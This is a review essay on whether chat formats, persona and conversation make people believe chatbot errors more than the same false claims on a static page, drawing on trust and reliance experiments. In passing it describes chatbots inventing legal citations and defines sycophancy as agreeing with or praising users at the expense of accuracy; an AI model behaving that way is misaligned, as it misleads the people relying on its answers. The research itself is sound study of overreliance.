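# Why people believe chatbot errors: separating the effects of conversation and persona from the false content

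## What would it mean for a chatbot to add trust beyond what it says?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary prose using large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce language from very large amounts of text. Some of their answers are wrong, but these often look just like right ones, and people act on them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that an LLM had made up. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) mentions a customer whom Air Canada's chatbot misled about bereavement fares.

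Cases like these don't show why people believed the error. The airline's customer might have believed the same wrong rule on an ordinary help page, in which case the error alone caused the harm. Or something about the chatbot may have made the error easier to believe, such as its fluent wording, the back-and-forth, or the friendly manner. Many people assume this second explanation, though Shao, writing in 2025, still called the persuasive effect of fluency and an authoritative tone speculative.

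In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) ran an experiment that included a false claim from a fact-checking service, that 80% of people with high blood pressure do not need drugs for it. A reader could see this claim in several places. On a web page, it appears under a headline, perhaps with a photograph and sharing buttons. In a search result, it is one line in a list, and the links around it may contradict it. In a textbook, it appears in a chapter on the heart, and the reader assumes that an editor checked it. In a chat, it is an answer to a reader who has just typed that their doctor wants to put them on tablets. The words appear one by one under the question, perhaps after a line of sympathy about side effects.

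A chatbot adds trust beyond what it says if the same reader would believe the same false claim more in a chat reply than elsewhere, such as on a plain page. The content accounts for whatever belief the reader would have in the claim on a plain page.

### What a chat product bundles together

A chat reply differs from a web page in many ways at once:

- claims: what the text asserts, errors included;
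- wording: how fluent, simple or confident the sentences are;
- presentation format: the layout and delivery of the text, such as an encyclopedia page, a chat window or typed-out words;
- interactivity: the user's ability to ask, reply and receive an answer to what they said;
- tailoring: fitting the information to what a particular user said or believes;
- source label: what users learn about who or what wrote the text;
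- persona: the character the system presents, such as its name, tone, warmth or claimed role;
- sycophancy: the system's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy.

Suppose researchers give one group a chatbot and another a health website, let both look up questions about blood pressure, and find more false beliefs in the chatbot group. Any item on the list could be the reason, including the number of errors. Say the chatbot gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, the website gets 10 wrong, and readers believe six in ten wrong answers from either source. Per 100 questions, chatbot users end up with 12 false beliefs and website users with 6. The chatbot has misled people twice as often without adding any trust. Failing to separate trust from error rates is a weakness in the literature. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility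 judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, point out that earlier work on chat and search let the information itself differ.

A finding of no difference is just as hard to interpret, because a warm persona might raise belief while the label "AI" lowers it, and the two effects could cancel out.

The usual remedy is a content-matched comparison, an experiment in which every group receives the same claims, errors included, in different formats. This rules out the claims as the cause of any difference between groups, but other features of the formats can still vary together. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero matched their texts closely, for example, yet their article had a photograph and their chat had none. Interactivity and tailoring can't be matched at all, because a chatbot's replies depend on what the user types, so two people who talk freely with it will not read the same text.

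Ibrahim and colleagues list users' experience, cognitive capacity and biases among the causes of misplaced reliance, along with features of the model and the interface. Experimenters can balance differences between users by assigning them to groups at random, but this doesn't separate the effects of different product features.

### Credibility, trust and reliance

The everyday word "trust" covers several things that researchers measure separately. Message credibility is how true a reader judges a particular piece of information to be. *Measuring message credibility* (Appelman and Sundar, 2016) proposed asking readers how well the words "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe a text. Source trust is how trustworthy a person says a system or outlet is in general. Someone might rate Wikipedia 6 out of 7 as a source but rate one odd sentence in it 3. Anderl and colleagues asked for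 both kinds of rating and found opposite patterns, so people saying in a survey that they distrust chatbots is weak evidence about whether they will believe a chatbot's next answer.

Reliance is a behaviour, and overreliance means accepting or acting on an AI answer that is wrong. A programmer who accepts insecure code from an LLM has overrelied, whatever they think of the tool. Underreliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns anyone measuring reliance that agreement with an AI system does not show good judgement. If a system is right 95 times in 100, a user who accepts every answer will look sensible 95 times and overrely five times, without ever distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

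Trust and reliance tend to go together, but only loosely. In the experiments behind *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the correlation between users' trust and their overreliance ran from 0.50 to 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Part of the reason, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, is that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A patient with little trust in chatbots may still follow a false reply and skip the tablets because it is midnight and no doctor is available. Another may believe the reply but take the tablets because a spouse insists. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had low trust in AI but relied on it heavily, and the reverse was true for human experts.

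Reliance on health claims is also hard to observe. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) notes that appropriate reliance in health searches is difficult to define and to score from behaviour. No experimenter could let patients stop their treatment to test whether they believed a claim. Credibility ratings are the practical substitute, though they are only indirect evidence of what people would do.

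The last term is discernment, which Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, compute by subtracting the average credibility rating of false items from the average rating of true ones. A reader who believes everything or doubts everything has a discernment of zero.

### A worked example

Suppose three groups rate the same true and false health claims from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). One group reads the claims on a web page, and the other two each read them in a different chat product. The numbers are invented.

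| Format | True items | False items | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Chat A | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Chat B | 5.5 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

On the web page, belief in the false items already averages 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, without any chatbot. Chat A raises belief in true and false items alike by half a point, so its readers believe errors more but separate them from true statements as well as before. Chat B raises belief only in the false items, so discernment falls from 1.5 to 0.7.

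Chat B is worse for judging information, but Chat A can still do harm even though discernment holds steady. A reader whose ratings match the averages, and who acts on any claim they rate at 4.5 or higher, would ignore the false claim about blood pressure on the web page but act on it in either chat. Whether Chat A does more good than harm overall depends on how many of its claims are false and how much damage those claims do.

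Discernment can also fall without readers believing errors more. If a third chat scored 4.7 for true items and 4.0 for false ones, its discernment would be 0.7, the same as Chat B's, but its readers would have become too doubtful of the truth and no more gullible about errors. The two chats would be indistinguishable in a study that reported only discernment, and a study that used only false items would miss the lower belief in true ones, because false items also score 4.0 on the web page.

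The result of the subtraction also depends on how people use the rating scale, as Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024) show in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*. In their model, the reader forms an impression of how true each item seems. True items seem truer on average than false ones, by a fixed one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the impressions scatter). The reader then sets six cut-off points that turn impressions into ratings from 1 to 7. If the cut-offs are spread out, true items average about 4.5 and false ones about 3.5, a difference of roughly 1.0. If the reader gives mostly 1s and 7s, the averages become 5.09 and 2.91, a difference of 2.18. The difference more than doubles even though the reader is equally able to tell true from false in both cases.

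Chat B's scores could arise with no loss of ability. Suppose its readers were more reluctant to use the ends of the scale, which pulled the web page's averages of 5.5 and 4.0 in to 4.7 and 4.0. If they also rated every item 0.8 higher, the averages would be 5.5 and 4.8, exactly the scores in the table.

Higham and colleagues recommend a measure based on the order of individual ratings, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. This measure changed by only 0.019 across the ways of using the scale that they modelled. Many studies report only averages, so a modest drop in discernment in one of them deserves some caution.

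### Why a chatbot might add trust, and why it might not

Several theories give reasons to expect an added effect. They attribute it to different features of the chatbot, so an experiment that varies only the whole product cannot distinguish between them.

The best-known theory is Computers Are Social Actors, which Nass and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they don't believe the machine is a person. In the original 1994 experiment, a desktop computer tutored people and then asked them how well it had done. They rated it more favorably when that computer asked than when an identical one in another room did, as if out of politeness. If chatbots trigger the same automatic response, persona and dialogue should affect trust through what researchers call social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being.

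Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the 1994 procedure and found no politeness effect, and suggests that people may respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. However, a chatbot offers far more social cues than the 1994 machine, which called itself "this computer" and never "I". Even so, politeness is not the same as belief, since people are polite to many strangers whose medical advice they would ignore.

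A second theory concerns conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, the philosopher's maxims of conversation include "Try to make your contribution one that is true". Listeners who expect a speaker to follow this maxim will start by believing what they hear. Levine's *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* goes further, claiming that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and usually do not even think to doubt them. Anderl and colleagues apply Grice's maxim to chatbots, whose replies look like turns in a conversation. If the presumption of truth increases belief in every statement equally, the result should resemble Chat A. If it also makes readers skip the checks that would have caught an error, the result should look more like Chat B. Levine's theory is about lying, though, and a chatbot's error need not involve any intent to deceive, so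 the usual triggers for suspicion, such as a motive to lie, may be missing.

The third theory is that the source label itself adds trust, because many people assume machines are objective and free of the emotions and hidden interests that influence human advice. Researchers call this shortcut the machine heuristic. Some of the people interviewed for *Generative Confidants* (2026), who used AI for emotional support, described it as objective and unbiased. If readers rely on this heuristic, labelling text "written by AI" should make it more credible to them even on a static page. Some of that extra trust could be reasonable. If a system is right more often than the average web page, readers have grounds to give its claims more credit, even though they will sometimes believe its errors as a result.

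Another factor is processing fluency, which is how easy a message feels to read and understand. Simple words, large type and strong contrast all make reading easier, and text that is easy to read tends to feel true. Repetition works in a similar way. People process a claim more easily when they have met it before, and they rate it as truer. A well-written false sentence should gain as much from fluency on a website as in a chat, so fluency favours chatbots only to the extent that their writing is easier to read than the alternatives.

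The opposing view is simply that belief follows evidence. Readers compare a claim with what they already know, notice when it is odd, and pay limited attention to how it is presented. Pfänder and Altay's review of news experiments lends this view some support: people generally rated true news as more accurate than false news, and they erred towards doubt. Pfänder and Altay also suggest that Levine's default may not apply to news, since trust in journalists is low and many readers do not expect a story to be true. On this view, readers should believe the blood pressure claim equally in all four places. However, the evidence comes from news items such as headlines, and readers often have some sense of what a fake headline looks like, whereas few have a comparable sense of how many patients need medication.

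Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on automated systems, especially after seeing one make a mistake. Like the machine heuristic, it acts through the source label, but it would make people believe a false claim less when they know that a machine wrote it. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the subject. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that people accept AI more readily for calculation and prediction than for healthcare or moral judgement. So the label "AI" could well make people less likely to believe a chatbot's claim about blood pressure tablets, and any added trust would have to come from the other features bundled with the label.

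## Is the same error believed more in a chat window than on a static page?

People probably believe the same error modestly more in a chat window than on a static page, though the evidence comes from a handful of experiments. Two teams tested this most directly by showing people the same false statements in both formats. Other researchers compared the formats using correct text. Their studies can't show whether people believe errors more in a chat, but they help explain what the format changes.

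### Planted errors in an encyclopedia, a chat and a voice assistant

Anderl and colleagues ran two experiments with adults in the UK in 2023. In Experiment 1, 556 people received answers to six general knowledge questions without asking any themselves. The questions included what appendicitis is and how many people died when the Titanic sank. One group read the answers in screenshots of Wikipedia. Another watched screen recordings in which a user asked ChatGPT each question and the reply appeared as if it were being typed. A third watched videos of an Alexa speaker reading the answers aloud.

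The researchers wrote accurate answers from Wikipedia and other reliable sources, then made a second version of each with two to four errors. Every participant received three accurate answers and three faulty ones. Half the participants saw the accurate version of a given answer and half saw the faulty one, so that differences in how believable the topics were wouldn't skew the comparison. Some errors were wrong facts, and others were contradictions that a reader could catch without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed.

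People rated the accurate answers as more credible, so many of them did notice that something was wrong with the faulty ones. In both experiments, the chat and voice groups combined gave higher ratings than the encyclopedia group. Discernment between accurate and faulty answers was clearly lower with the voice assistant than with the encyclopedia (p < .001 in Experiment 1 and p = .008 in Experiment 2, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the format had no effect).

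The evidence on typed chat is weaker. In Experiment 1, discernment did not differ significantly between the chat and encyclopedia groups (p = .212). In Experiment 2, with 666 new participants and four of the six topics, it was lower in the chat group (p = .029). These results are compatible, since a small effect will often reach significance in one experiment but not in another. Anderl and colleagues predicted the result of Experiment 2 from the pattern in Experiment 1, so the difference apparently ran the same way both times. Combining the two p-values by Stouffer's method gives about .015. That is reasonable evidence of some loss of discernment, though a third experiment could change this conclusion.

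The loss was also small. The interaction between format and accuracy, which measures how much discernment depended on format, accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings in Experiment 1 and 2% in Experiment 2, after excluding variation explained by other factors. Those figures include the voice assistant. Accuracy itself accounted for 22% and 6%, so whether an answer contained errors affected people's ratings much more than the format it appeared in.

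Anderl and colleagues dropped two topics between the experiments. One was the wolf question, which people found less credible than the others. The other asked how many bones the human body has, and the chat and voice groups had rated its faulty answer slightly higher than the accurate one. Dropping the bones question should have made a loss of discernment harder, not easier, to find in Experiment 2, yet the chat group still showed one.

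### Brand and reputation

Half of the participants in Experiment 2 saw versions without names or logos. Branding had no detectable effect on how credible people found the answers (p = .973) or on the differences between formats (p = .911). ChatGPT's fame therefore doesn't explain the result. The source label still might, because chatbots and encyclopedias are recognizable even without branding.

At the end of each experiment, participants rated how trustworthy they found various sources in general. Both times they rated encyclopedias highest, and their ratings of chatbots and voice assistants did not differ significantly. Yet they had just rated answers from the chatbot and the voice assistant as more credible than the encyclopedia's. If they had judged each answer by its source's reputation, they would have rated the encyclopedia's answers higher.

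The data show no sign of one possible explanation, that people check less when they are talking to a machine. About 7% of participants in each experiment admitted looking up the answers online, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The share did not differ significantly between formats, but so few people checked that only a large difference would have shown up.

### Social presence as an explanation

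Anderl and colleagues also asked participants how they experienced the answers. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Encyclopedia | Typed chat | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence, Experiment 1 | 2.49 | 3.72 | 3.41 |
| Social presence, Experiment 2 | 2.56 | 3.53 | 3.26 |
| Processing fluency, Experiment 1 | 5.97 | 5.95 | 5.61 |
| Processing fluency, Experiment 2 | 5.90 | 5.77 | 5.45 |
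| Enjoyment, Experiment 1 | 5.24 | 4.96 | 4.60 |
| Enjoyment, Experiment 2 | 4.53 | 4.99 | 4.32 |

Social presence was about a point higher for typed chat than for the encyclopedia, even though participants were only watching a recording. Fluency did not differ significantly between the two text formats, as expected with identical sentences, so it is a poor explanation for any difference between them. Better wording may still matter when the sentences differ. Enjoyment is also a poor explanation, because the chat group enjoyed the answers significantly more than the encyclopedia group only in Experiment 2.

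The obvious remaining explanation is social presence, and a mediation analysis seems to support it. The analysis estimates how much the format changes social presence, then how strongly social presence is associated with credibility among people who saw the same format. Multiplying the two gives an "indirect effect", the part of the format's influence on credibility that supposedly passes through social presence. This effect was positive and significant in both experiments.

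The second estimate can be biased because the researchers randomly assigned people to formats but could not randomly assign how much social presence they felt. Suppose that a chat window raises social presence by one point and has no effect on belief, and that half the readers are generous and add a point to every rating they give. Within each format, the generous readers will score a point higher on both social presence and credibility. Multiplying these two one-point estimates will make it appear that social presence raises belief by one point. Because the total effect is zero, the analysis will also produce a "direct effect" of minus one point, and the two will seem to cancel out.

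Causation could also run the other way, because participants answered the social presence questions after rating all the answers. Someone who had found the answers convincing might have been more inclined to say that an intelligent being was behind them. For this kind of reason, Anderl and colleagues warn against reading the analysis as causal. They also report that including the mediators did not substantially reduce the direct effect of format. They suggest that positive and negative influences offset each other, but a factor they did not measure would explain the finding equally well.

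One possible explanation is the pace of the typing. Someone watching text appear tends to follow the newest words, while someone reading a page can easily look back and compare two sentences. Some of the planted errors were contradictions within an answer, so participants could have missed them in the video without being more trusting. Participants reported putting similar mental effort into every format, which gives this explanation little support, though people can make the same effort and still miss different things.

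### False health claims in an article, a chat and a forum

Typing does not fully explain the effect, since Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found a larger one using still pictures of a chat. Their 405 participants, mostly Polish students and 80% women, each read four short health texts in a single format: an online article, an exchange with ChatGPT or a post on a discussion forum. Two texts were true, one stating that soaking the feet in warm water can help to bring down a fever and the other that vitamin C does not prevent infections. Of the two false texts, one promoted urine therapy and the other made the claim about blood pressure drugs. Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5.

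| Format | True texts | False texts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT exchange | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

(The discernment figures come from unrounded averages.) Readers of the ChatGPT exchange rated the false texts 0.38 points higher than readers of the article did (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.63), a little under half a standard deviation. Ratings of the true texts did not differ significantly between formats (p = .514). This pattern resembles Chat B in the earlier worked example, where belief rose only for false claims.

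Even so, the average rating for false texts stayed below the midpoint of 3 in every format. The chat made readers less sure that the claims were wrong, but on average they still doubted them.

The chat readers seem to have been worse at telling true texts from false ones, and not just more cautious with the rating scale. Caution could explain the averages, because it would move ratings towards the midpoint of 3. That would raise the ratings of false texts and barely change those of true texts, which already averaged close to 3. Moving every article rating 47% closer to the midpoint gives exactly the chat group's averages, 3.09 for true texts and 2.56 for false ones. But it would also shrink the standard deviations by almost half, and they were slightly higher in the chat group than in the article group (0.86 vs. 0.85 for false texts and 0.85 vs. 0.78 for true texts).

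Experience with chatbots did not visibly protect people from believing the errors. Among the 146 people who saw the ChatGPT exchange, those who used such systems more often rated the false texts about the same as everyone else (r = −0.06, where 0 means no relationship). With a group this size, the experiment could easily have missed a weak relationship in either direction.

### Why did the forum beat the chatbot?

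Readers believed false claims most when they came in a forum post, which scored 0.28 points above the ChatGPT exchange (p = .032). Belief in false claims can therefore rise even when readers don't think an AI wrote them.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero included the forum because it shares a conversational form with the chatbot but has human authors. They interpret the result as a sign that conversational and community formats generally make false claims more credible. On this reading, the forum and the chat both gain credibility from looking like one person answering another, but the chat loses some of it because readers are wary of machines. The two formats could also have gained credibility for different reasons, since a forum post offers the experience of other patients, which a ChatGPT exchange doesn't.

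Another possibility is that the article lowered belief and the chat did not raise it. The experiment had no plain text condition as a baseline. An online article that promotes urine therapy, complete with sharing buttons, may remind people of the clickbait they have learned to distrust. In that case, the difference would come more from the online article than from the chatbot, and people might have believed a textbook page as much as the chat, or more.

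Several differences between the materials also complicate the comparison. For example, the forum displayed a username that suggested health expertise, so some readers may have thought a doctor was writing. This could explain why the forum scored higher than the chatbot, but not why the chatbot scored higher than the article. Even for the forum, the explanation fits poorly, because an expert's name should also make true claims more credible, and the true texts scored almost the same there as in the article.

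Only the article had a photograph. A photograph that made the page look unprofessional or distracted readers should have affected belief in all four texts, so it is hard to see why it would lower belief in only the false ones. It could do so if it made a particular claim look ridiculous, which is easier to imagine for urine therapy than for blood pressure.

The small number of texts is a more serious problem. With only two false texts, one could have produced the entire effect if readers had rated it nearly 0.8 points higher in the chat than in the article. The low p-value means that another group of similar readers would probably respond to these two texts in the same way. It doesn't show that the effect would hold for other false claims, however many readers take part. Anderl and colleagues had more topics, which helps a little, and they got consistent results from a model that allowed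 for differences between topics.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also excluded 49 people who afterwards misidentified the format they had seen. Such exclusions can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates, because one format may lose more inattentive readers than another. The final groups had 141 people for the article, 146 for the chat and 118 for the forum. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size, but the gap is still a reason to trust the comparison between article and chat more than any comparison with the forum.

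Finally, every format was a still image, so the chat only partly resembled a real one, where people type a question, wait for a reply and can respond to it. But the still images also make the result more informative, because neither movement nor live dialogue can explain it.

### Does correct text gain as well?

An earlier study, *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023), found no effect of format. Its 606 English-speaking participants read four short factual texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate, shown as images of ChatGPT, Wikipedia or a plain page. Half of the texts came from Wikipedia and half from ChatGPT, and people saw both kinds in every format. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three formats. Competence ratings, which covered how accurate, complete and knowledgeable a text seemed, were nearly identical (p =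 .998), and people spent about as long reading in each format.

Anderl and colleagues suggest that the difference disappeared because still images made ChatGPT seem less conversational. That explanation is weaker now that Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero have found a difference using still images too. A simpler explanation is that Huschens and colleagues used texts without major errors. Their experiment could therefore test only whether a chat window makes people believe correct statements more, and Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's results agree with theirs on that point. People also rated the texts so highly that a chat window could hardly have raised the ratings.

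However, correct text seems to gain credibility when it unfolds as a chat. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues gave 1,059 German adults accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. It came either from a chatbot called ChatAI or from a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt", who answered questions online. For each source, half of the participants watched a chat unfold with typing indicators, and the rest saw all the text at once under headings. The content was equivalent in all four versions.

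In Greussing and colleagues' study, people judged the unfolding chat more objective than the static version, and they found its information more credible and its source more trustworthy. This was true for both the chatbot and the scientist. The researchers had expected the chat to seem less objective because it would seem more human. The two versions had the same facts and source label, but they differed in headings as well as movement, since only the static version had headings.

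Labelling the source as a chatbot rather than a scientist lowered people's ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, the information's credibility averaged 4.96 for the chatbot and 5.38 for the scientist, and the source's trustworthiness averaged 5.11 and 5.64. Unfolding text raised ratings of objectivity about as much as the scientist label did (standardised coefficients of 0.19 and 0.18), so the two effects would nearly cancel out in a comparison between a chatbot with unfolding text and a static page by a scientist.

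A warning attached to the chatbot had much less effect than the label. In a separate experiment with 508 people, Greussing and colleagues told half the participants that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that quality might suffer. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in the chatbot or the credibility of its information. Although 55% failed a question about the warning, the result was much the same among those who passed.

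Greussing and colleagues also cite Bhat (2025), who compared dynamic and static presentation of AI text, and Zierau and colleagues (2021). According to their summary, these studies found that systems seem warmer, more competent and more trustworthy when text unfolds dynamically. Those are mostly impressions of the system, and they may not predict whether people believe what it says. Participants in Anderl's experiments rated chatbots poorly as a source but believed their answers anyway.

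### The same answer, typed out or shown at once

A software fault on a French government website provided a sharper test of the effect of moving text. The site, compar:IA, lets visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question, read the answers side by side and vote for one. In March 2026, to save money, it began sometimes reusing an answer that the same model had already given to the same question. Stored answers were supposed to appear gradually, like new ones, but the fault meant that they usually appeared in about a third of a second, while new answers typically took around four seconds.

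Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found 265 texts that had received clear votes both when visitors watched them appear word by word and when they arrived all at once. The texts won 57% of these votes in the first case and 29% in the second. Visitors could also say what they disliked about an answer, and they were 7 percentage points more likely to call the same text incorrect when it arrived all at once and 12 points more likely to call it superficial.

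Both versions appeared in the same chat window, with no difference in brand or persona, so the experiment isolates delivery better than any of the others. People don't seem to have rewarded the extra waiting, because among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones did no better in the votes. Part of the penalty for answers that appeared all at once came from the contrast with a gradual answer beside them. When both answers appeared all at once, the penalty was smaller, but visitors still gave fewer approving reactions than when both appeared gradually.

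The votes are weak evidence that moving text makes people believe errors, because they are choices between two answers and nobody checked which answers were wrong. Visitors who called a text incorrect may also have been justifying a preference they already had. People on a chat site are used to watching text appear, so a sudden block of words may look like a canned response there, whereas nobody expects the text on an encyclopedia page to type itself. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025), a laboratory experiment on writing tools, varied the speed at which the same texts appeared and found only a small effect on how people judged their quality. Ratings peaked slightly above normal reading speed, which was also the speed people found most comfortable.

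These studies suggest that a chat window may increase belief in two ways. Text that appears gradually seems to gain credibility even when it is correct, as in the German experiment. A static conversation layout seems to make false claims in particular more believable, though that finding rests on two texts in one experiment. Anderl's typed-out videos combined both features, so they can't separate the two effects. None of these experiments showed people the same false text in the same chat window, once static and once appearing gradually, so the size of each effect on belief in errors remains unknown.

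### When conversation makes people more suspicious

In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) found that people react more strongly to missing information in a conversation than in a listing. This is another reason to doubt that conversation simply lowers people's guard.

In the first experiment, 1,811 Americans imagined choosing a restaurant in Los Angeles. Some saw a page from the review site Yelp, some heard a recorded phone call to the restaurant, and some got both. The restaurant's hygiene grade varied. When the grade was missing, people who heard the call were much less willing to eat there than people who saw the page, and they were more likely to remember afterwards that it was missing. The reaction was weaker among people who got both.

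The wording could explain part of this. On the page, a missing grade appeared as a dash or as "Not Reported by Owner". On the phone, a receptionist might reply, "I'm not prepared to share that information", which would put off many diners in any format. The second experiment, with 905 people, came closer to a fair comparison. The Google Assistant said that the owner had decided not to give the grade, nearly the same statement as on the Yelp page. People were again less willing to eat there, whether they heard the exchange or read it as a chat in a screenshot, though the spoken version had a stronger effect. A third experiment, about hiring a dog walker, used the same sentence in a spoken exchange and on a screen, and the researchers report that the effect appeared there too.

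In the first experiment, conversation also made people more sensitive to the grades, not less. Compared with those who saw the Yelp page, people who heard the call were more willing to eat at a restaurant with an A and less willing to eat at one with a C. This effect did not recur in the second experiment, which left out the C grade and so gave people less to react to.

These findings can be compatible with those on false claims. Grice's account of conversation also explains why listeners notice a refusal to answer. If speakers normally try to be helpful, listeners will look for a reason when an answer is obviously missing, and the most likely reason is that somebody has something to hide. The same expectation would then make people more accepting of a false statement and more suspicious of a refusal.

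The suspicion depends on knowing that something is missing. In all three experiments, people who didn't get the information learned that it was unavailable. But if a chatbot wrongly tells a patient to skip blood pressure tablets and doesn't mention the risk of a stroke, the answer looks complete to a patient who doesn't know about that risk.

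## Are people misled more by chatbots than by search engines or textbooks?

People can end up with more wrong answers after using a chatbot than after using a search engine, but nobody has shown that they would have rejected the same errors on a search page or in a textbook. In most studies that compare these tools, each tool supplied its own information, so the groups saw different errors or hardly any.

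Chatbots are hard to compare with search engines partly because it is hard to match their content. Researchers can paste an encyclopedia article into a chat window word for word, but a search engine returns a list of pages by different authors, and the user decides which to open. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) says that this list lets people see whether sources agree, and that the name of a website or publisher gives them a clue to its reliability. A chatbot usually merges everything into one answer. Search could therefore mislead people less even if they trusted every sentence equally, because a wrong figure is more likely to appear near a right one.

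### A wrong figure for a Toyota

In Spatharioti and colleagues' first experiment, the two groups were not exposed to the same errors. Ninety Americans imagined running an urban delivery service and made five choices, each between two SUVs. The better vehicle was always the one with more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either a search engine based on Microsoft's Bing or an AI tool that answered in prose and was based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The AI tool could not hold a conversation, so dialogue can't explain any difference between the groups.

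The first four choices were easy for the AI tool. People chose correctly about 95% of the time with it and 92% with the search engine, and the difference was not significant. The fifth choice involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The task required the cargo space with the rear seats folded down, but the AI tool tended to give the figure with the seats up, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one. People chose correctly 47% of the time with the AI tool and 93% with the search engine.

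The search group never saw the AI's mistake, and their searches often led to product comparison pages that listed the measurements they needed. So that gap of 46 percentage points doesn't measure how much more people trust AI answers.

The 51 people who used the AI tool got different answers depending on how they phrased the query. Most of those who pasted in the whole question got a wrong answer, while those who put it in their own words or split it into several queries tended to get correct ones. Overall, 27 people got a wrong answer and 24 a correct one. All 27 chose the wrong car and all 24 chose the right one. The 47% is therefore the share of people who got a correct answer from the tool.

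To measure the effect of the AI format, the researchers would have needed to know how many people in the search group would have chosen wrongly if their results had contained the same false figure. If nearly all of them would have, the format had almost no effect. That is quite possible, because few people know a 4Runner's cargo capacity, and a wrong number looks no odder on a car website than in an AI answer.

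The experiment does show that people rarely caught the error themselves. Nobody who received a wrong answer went back to ask about a particular car or measurement. The two groups rated their results as similarly reliable (p = .91), so the people the tool misled apparently didn't realise it. They also had less opportunity to notice, since a choice took 1.6 minutes on average with the AI tool and 3.4 minutes with the search engine.

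Perfect agreement with a tool may overstate how much people believe it, though. Spatharioti and colleagues paid nothing extra for correct choices, and they concede that some participants may have thought their job was to report the tool's answer. Agreement was lower in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a small study of people answering questions with ChatGPT, where participants' final answers matched ChatGPT's wrong answer in 9 of 13 cases.

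### Colouring the doubtful numbers

The second experiment held the errors constant. All 120 participants used the same AI tool, which gave the same text to anyone who typed the same query, and the groups differed only in how numbers were highlighted. One group saw plain text. Another saw red highlighting on any number the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less, and a third saw the same red highlighting plus green on all other numbers.

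On the choice that the AI tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red highlighting and 58% with both colours. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. In the plain-text group, 19 people asked the tool for the full comparison in both the second task, where its answer was right, and the third, where it was wrong. Only two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question in either task, and all 19 got the third task wrong. In the highlighted groups, the 24 people who asked for the full comparison in the second task asked 5 follow-up questions, and the 31 who did so in the third asked 15.

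So presentation can strongly affect whether people act on a given error. But the highlighting also showed people which numbers to doubt. A chat window or a friendly tone provides no such hint, so this result is weak evidence about how much those features matter.

The test also favoured the highlighting. The researchers fed the model correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third task, so its errors tended to come with low probabilities. An error made with high confidence would appear in plain text, or even in green. The average reliability rating was 4.1 out of 5 with plain text, 3.8 with red and 4.0 with both colours, and neither difference from plain text was significant. As in earlier experiments, people's opinion of the tool was a poor guide to how they used its answers.

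### Trials that found no difference

One large trial compared chatbots with internet search, but it planted no errors and did not control which errors each group saw. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 UK residents research two of four political topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy). Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and the rest searched the internet. Before and after their research, participants rated their agreement with 16 statements, half of them false, on a seven-point scale.

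Chatbots and search engines were about equally effective in helping people believe the true statements more and the false ones less. Chatbot users spent roughly 18 minutes on research, and search users spent 20. The researchers also found no difference in follow-up trials that used sycophantic or persuasive prompts.

The result is good evidence against a large difference but weaker evidence that the tools are equivalent. In the statistical model, research improved discernment by 0.26, and the difference between the tools was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. They see the result as support for equivalence because the interval contains this whole range. The usual equivalence test requires the interval to fit inside the range, and this one is too wide. A difference of up to half the average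 benefit of research remains possible.

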